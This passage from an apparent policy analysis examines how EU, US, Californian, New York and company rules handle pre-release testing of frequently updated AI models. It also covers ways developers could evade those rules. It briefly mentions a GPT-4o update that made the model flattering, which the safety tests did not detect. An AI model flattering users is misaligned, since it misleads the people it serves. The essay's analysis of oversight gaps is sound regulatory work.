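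The Code is least strict about time. Both internal and outside evaluators should get enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and an appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. That figure is not a binding minimum, and few of the testing windows that outside evaluators have disclosed come close to it.

### A developer that ships every seven weeks

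The Code treats a developer that ships every seven weeks very differently depending on what it ships.

| Duty | A more capable model each time | A small update to the same model each time |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment before release | Every time | Only if the change materially undermines the last report |
| 20 business days of evaluation | Four weeks in every seven | Only when a full assessment is due |
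| Outside evaluators | Every time, unless the developer searches early and finds none qualified | None, if each version counts as similarly safe |
| Six-monthly report | Never due, because a successor arrives first | Waived while each version counts as similarly safe |

The developer in the middle column can comply by finishing each model by day 21 and giving evaluators the remaining 28 days. The evaluators will be busy for 57% of the year, which leaves some room for delays.

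The plan fails if the evaluators find an unacceptable risk, because the developer then has to add safeguards and assess the model again. A second full round would end on day 77, four weeks late and well into the next model's testing. The developer would be under pressure to call the risk acceptable, much like the pressure that seems to have affected drug reviewers near their deadlines. A company with a longer interval, or one that started testing earlier, could fit in a second round more easily.

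The AI Office may also get the evidence late. A developer must test a model before launch but can send the full report up to 15 business days afterward, provided the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and receives an interim report that justifies the release. With seven weeks between launches, the full report could arrive three weeks after one launch, leaving officials four weeks to read it before the next.

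The six-month rule hardly affects developers that often release better models. A developer can skip an update if a more capable model is less than a month away, so the rule applies only to developers that go about seven months without releasing one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic went that long in 2025 or 2026. The rule is more useful against a company that keeps one leading model in service for a year and changes it repeatedly.

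The table also shows why a developer would want its releases to count as small. A model that is similarly safe can become the comparison for the next one, once its own assessment is complete and the AI Office has its report. Minor increases could then add up over several releases. Old benchmarks can hide larger changes, because scores can't rise above 100% even if the next model is more dangerous. But the Code requires up-to-date benchmarks and a wide safety margin, so a developer that relied on an outdated test would be breaking it.

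If the older model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another model for comparison or complete the duties it skipped. In that time, a company that releases a model every seven weeks would release three more.

The Code also requires each Model Report to describe how the developer plans to improve the model over the following six months and what safeguards it intends to add. For this developer, that period would cover three or four releases. This requirement resembles the change plans for medical devices, except that the AI Office doesn't approve the plan and the developer can depart from it.

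### Enforcement in 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under the Act.

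On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The AI Office may not have enough people to check every release. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). OpenAI and Anthropic alone made ten launches between them from September 1 to November 17, about one every eight days. Some of those models could share a report, but officials would still have to work out what had changed.

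In July the AI Office met companies that had signed the Code to discuss how information about a model's real use could supplement evaluations done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information could reveal harms that emerge too slowly for four weeks of testing to detect.

The Code will probably change slowly. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies would be invited to sign any new version, and they can withdraw their signatures at any time.

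### The US review window

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days of review (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

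Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who may have it for a while before the public does. News stories often describe the 30 days as coming before the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still be within the framework.

The order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. Early access is partly meant to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences, so the delay could be useful even if the government's tests found nothing. But the order has no rule for later versions of a model the government has already seen. It states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

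In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone, but it began with a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The preview began on June 26, the administration cleared a wider launch by July 8, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

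The request therefore delayed the public launch by 13 days. Without it, OpenAI would have gone 63 days between general-purpose models instead of 76. After the review, OpenAI released four more sets of models by the end of October, two of them a week apart, so the review didn't lead to a slower pace. Reviews can overlap, and outsiders don't know which of those models the government reviewed.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to set the rules, with disclosure and access to the courts. It is a critic of the administration, but its main point is hard to dismiss, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best model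 has a strong reason to volunteer.

### A framework that nobody can read

The White House said it had finished its AI framework by the August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). At a meeting on August 4, it showed the details to more than ten companies. The framework covers only closed models, not those that anyone can download, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

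The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, critics had sued federal agencies over the lack of disclosure (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government had still not published it, and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters for testing because the UK's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced outside testers.

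The programme seems to be operating anyway. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Keeping some of the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the cyber benchmark classified but publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

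### California and New York

State laws deal more directly with changed models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law counts computing power used for later fine-tuning towards its size threshold, so updates can bring a model under the law. It sets no minimum testing time and doesn't define "substantially modified", so developers must make much the same judgement as under the EU Code.

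New York's RAISE Act, which legislators revised in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law requires the state to approve a model before its release. A federal law could also override both. 高 reports that OpenAI wants a single national standard to replace state rules, while Anthropic opposes overriding them unless the federal law is at least as strong.

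### Re-evaluation promises that companies made themselves

Developers wrote their own rules for repeated testing before governments did. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In 2024 Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

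If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, OpenAI's rule would require about 3.3 tests a year, Anthropic's compute rule 1.7 and Google's 1.3. These rules suited a period when most improvements came from larger training runs. Compute thresholds are little help in judging a new tool or a rewritten prompt, and they can fail to trigger a test after a round of post-training that uses little compute but changes the model's behaviour.

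The companies later loosened or replaced some of these clauses. In October 2024 Anthropic extended its three-month interval to six, partly to avoid rushed testing. This is sensible, because frequent deadlines can lead to more but worse assessments. Anthropic's 2026 policy instead relies on risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 framework replaced the doubling rule with broader categories, including updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. A developer can identify such gains only by testing, so this clause depends on routine tests that are good enough to detect them.

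OpenAI also narrowed a testing requirement without including the change in its published list of revisions. Steven Adler pointed out that the new framework no longer required tests on fine-tuned versions of a model unless the company planned to release the weights. Such an omission would now be harder to defend, because the EU Code requires a changelog for every update to a company's framework, and California requires large developers to publish and explain material changes within 30 days.

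### Three triggers instead of one

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague word "material" with three more specific triggers. Small changes would lead to small duties, and only the most serious changes would require a full evaluation.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model fully again |
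| Drift | A measurable change in answers across a large set of prompts, such as a shift in their meaning or in how well they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the prompt, filters, search system, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model) | Record the change publicly within a fixed time |

Suppose a developer makes 63 changes in a year, of which 50 set off only the component trigger, 10 the drift trigger and 3 the capability trigger. If every change needed a 28-day evaluation, one team would need almost five years to evaluate them all. If only the 3 changes that set off the capability trigger needed one, those evaluations would take 84 days. The numbers are invented, but they show how a rule could cover every prompt change without stopping frequent releases.

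The GPT-4o update shows a limit of the proposal. The model's tone changed so much that the update would probably have set off the drift trigger, but OpenAI would then have had to update only its documentation. The proposal would have required a full evaluation only if the safety tests measured flattery, which OpenAI's didn't.

The triggers would do more for people investigating a fault. When xAI restored Grok's old instructions in July 2025, a public record would have shown outsiders what had changed, though probably not in time to prevent the posts. OpenAI couldn't have recorded its accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time because it hadn't noticed the change, but a daily drift test might have revealed it in less than 25 days. The component and drift triggers would therefore work better together than alone.

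Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and leave open which behaviours matter most. They also expect developers to optimise for whatever tests the rule uses, while the model changes in ways those tests don't measure. Changing the tests regularly and giving qualified outsiders some private tests would reduce this problem but not solve it. The triggers also wouldn't help outsiders who aren't allowed to run tests, so the proposal includes legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest.

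### Objections and ways around the rules

A minimum testing time could delay safety fixes. If a fault harms 1,000 people a day, it would harm another 28,000 during a 28-day test of the repair. The EU Code mostly avoids this problem, because a change that only makes the model safer doesn't undermine the case for releasing it. A repair that requires retraining is a harder case, since it might also give the model new abilities. The developer could restore an older snapshot or tighten a filter while testing that repair.

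Triggers give developers a reason to split their changes so that each one stays under the threshold, unless the rule compares every version with the last one that had a full assessment. A minimum testing time of four weeks per release, by contrast, gives them a reason to combine seven small releases into two or three large ones.

A developer could also make a change in a part of the system that the rule doesn't cover. If only new weights need an assessment, the developer could get some of the same improvement by having the old model generate more reasoning before it answers. The EU Code and the component trigger both cover this kind of change.

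Large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones. If assessing each release costs $3 million, a developer that ships every seven weeks spends about $22 million a year on assessments. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 22% for one that earns $100 million. The EU Code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports, and California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These exemptions make the rules fairer, but a small company can still build a dangerous model.

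Secret rules increase this advantage. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have seen the US framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out. The review does exempt models that anyone can download, which benefits those developers. That exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds because a developer can't withdraw such a model after release.

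Longer testing before release can also mean longer internal use. The EU Code only partly addresses this, because it requires lighter evaluations throughout development but a full assessment only before the model reaches the market. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A company that releases a model every seven weeks could finish one, use it internally and launch it between two summaries.

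A rule could instead start the testing period when employees first use a model with tools. OpenAI ran Astra internally for at least 27 days before releasing it, almost as long as the EU's 20 business days. Outsiders could have tested the model during that time without delaying the launch, although they would have needed to repeat some tests on the final version.
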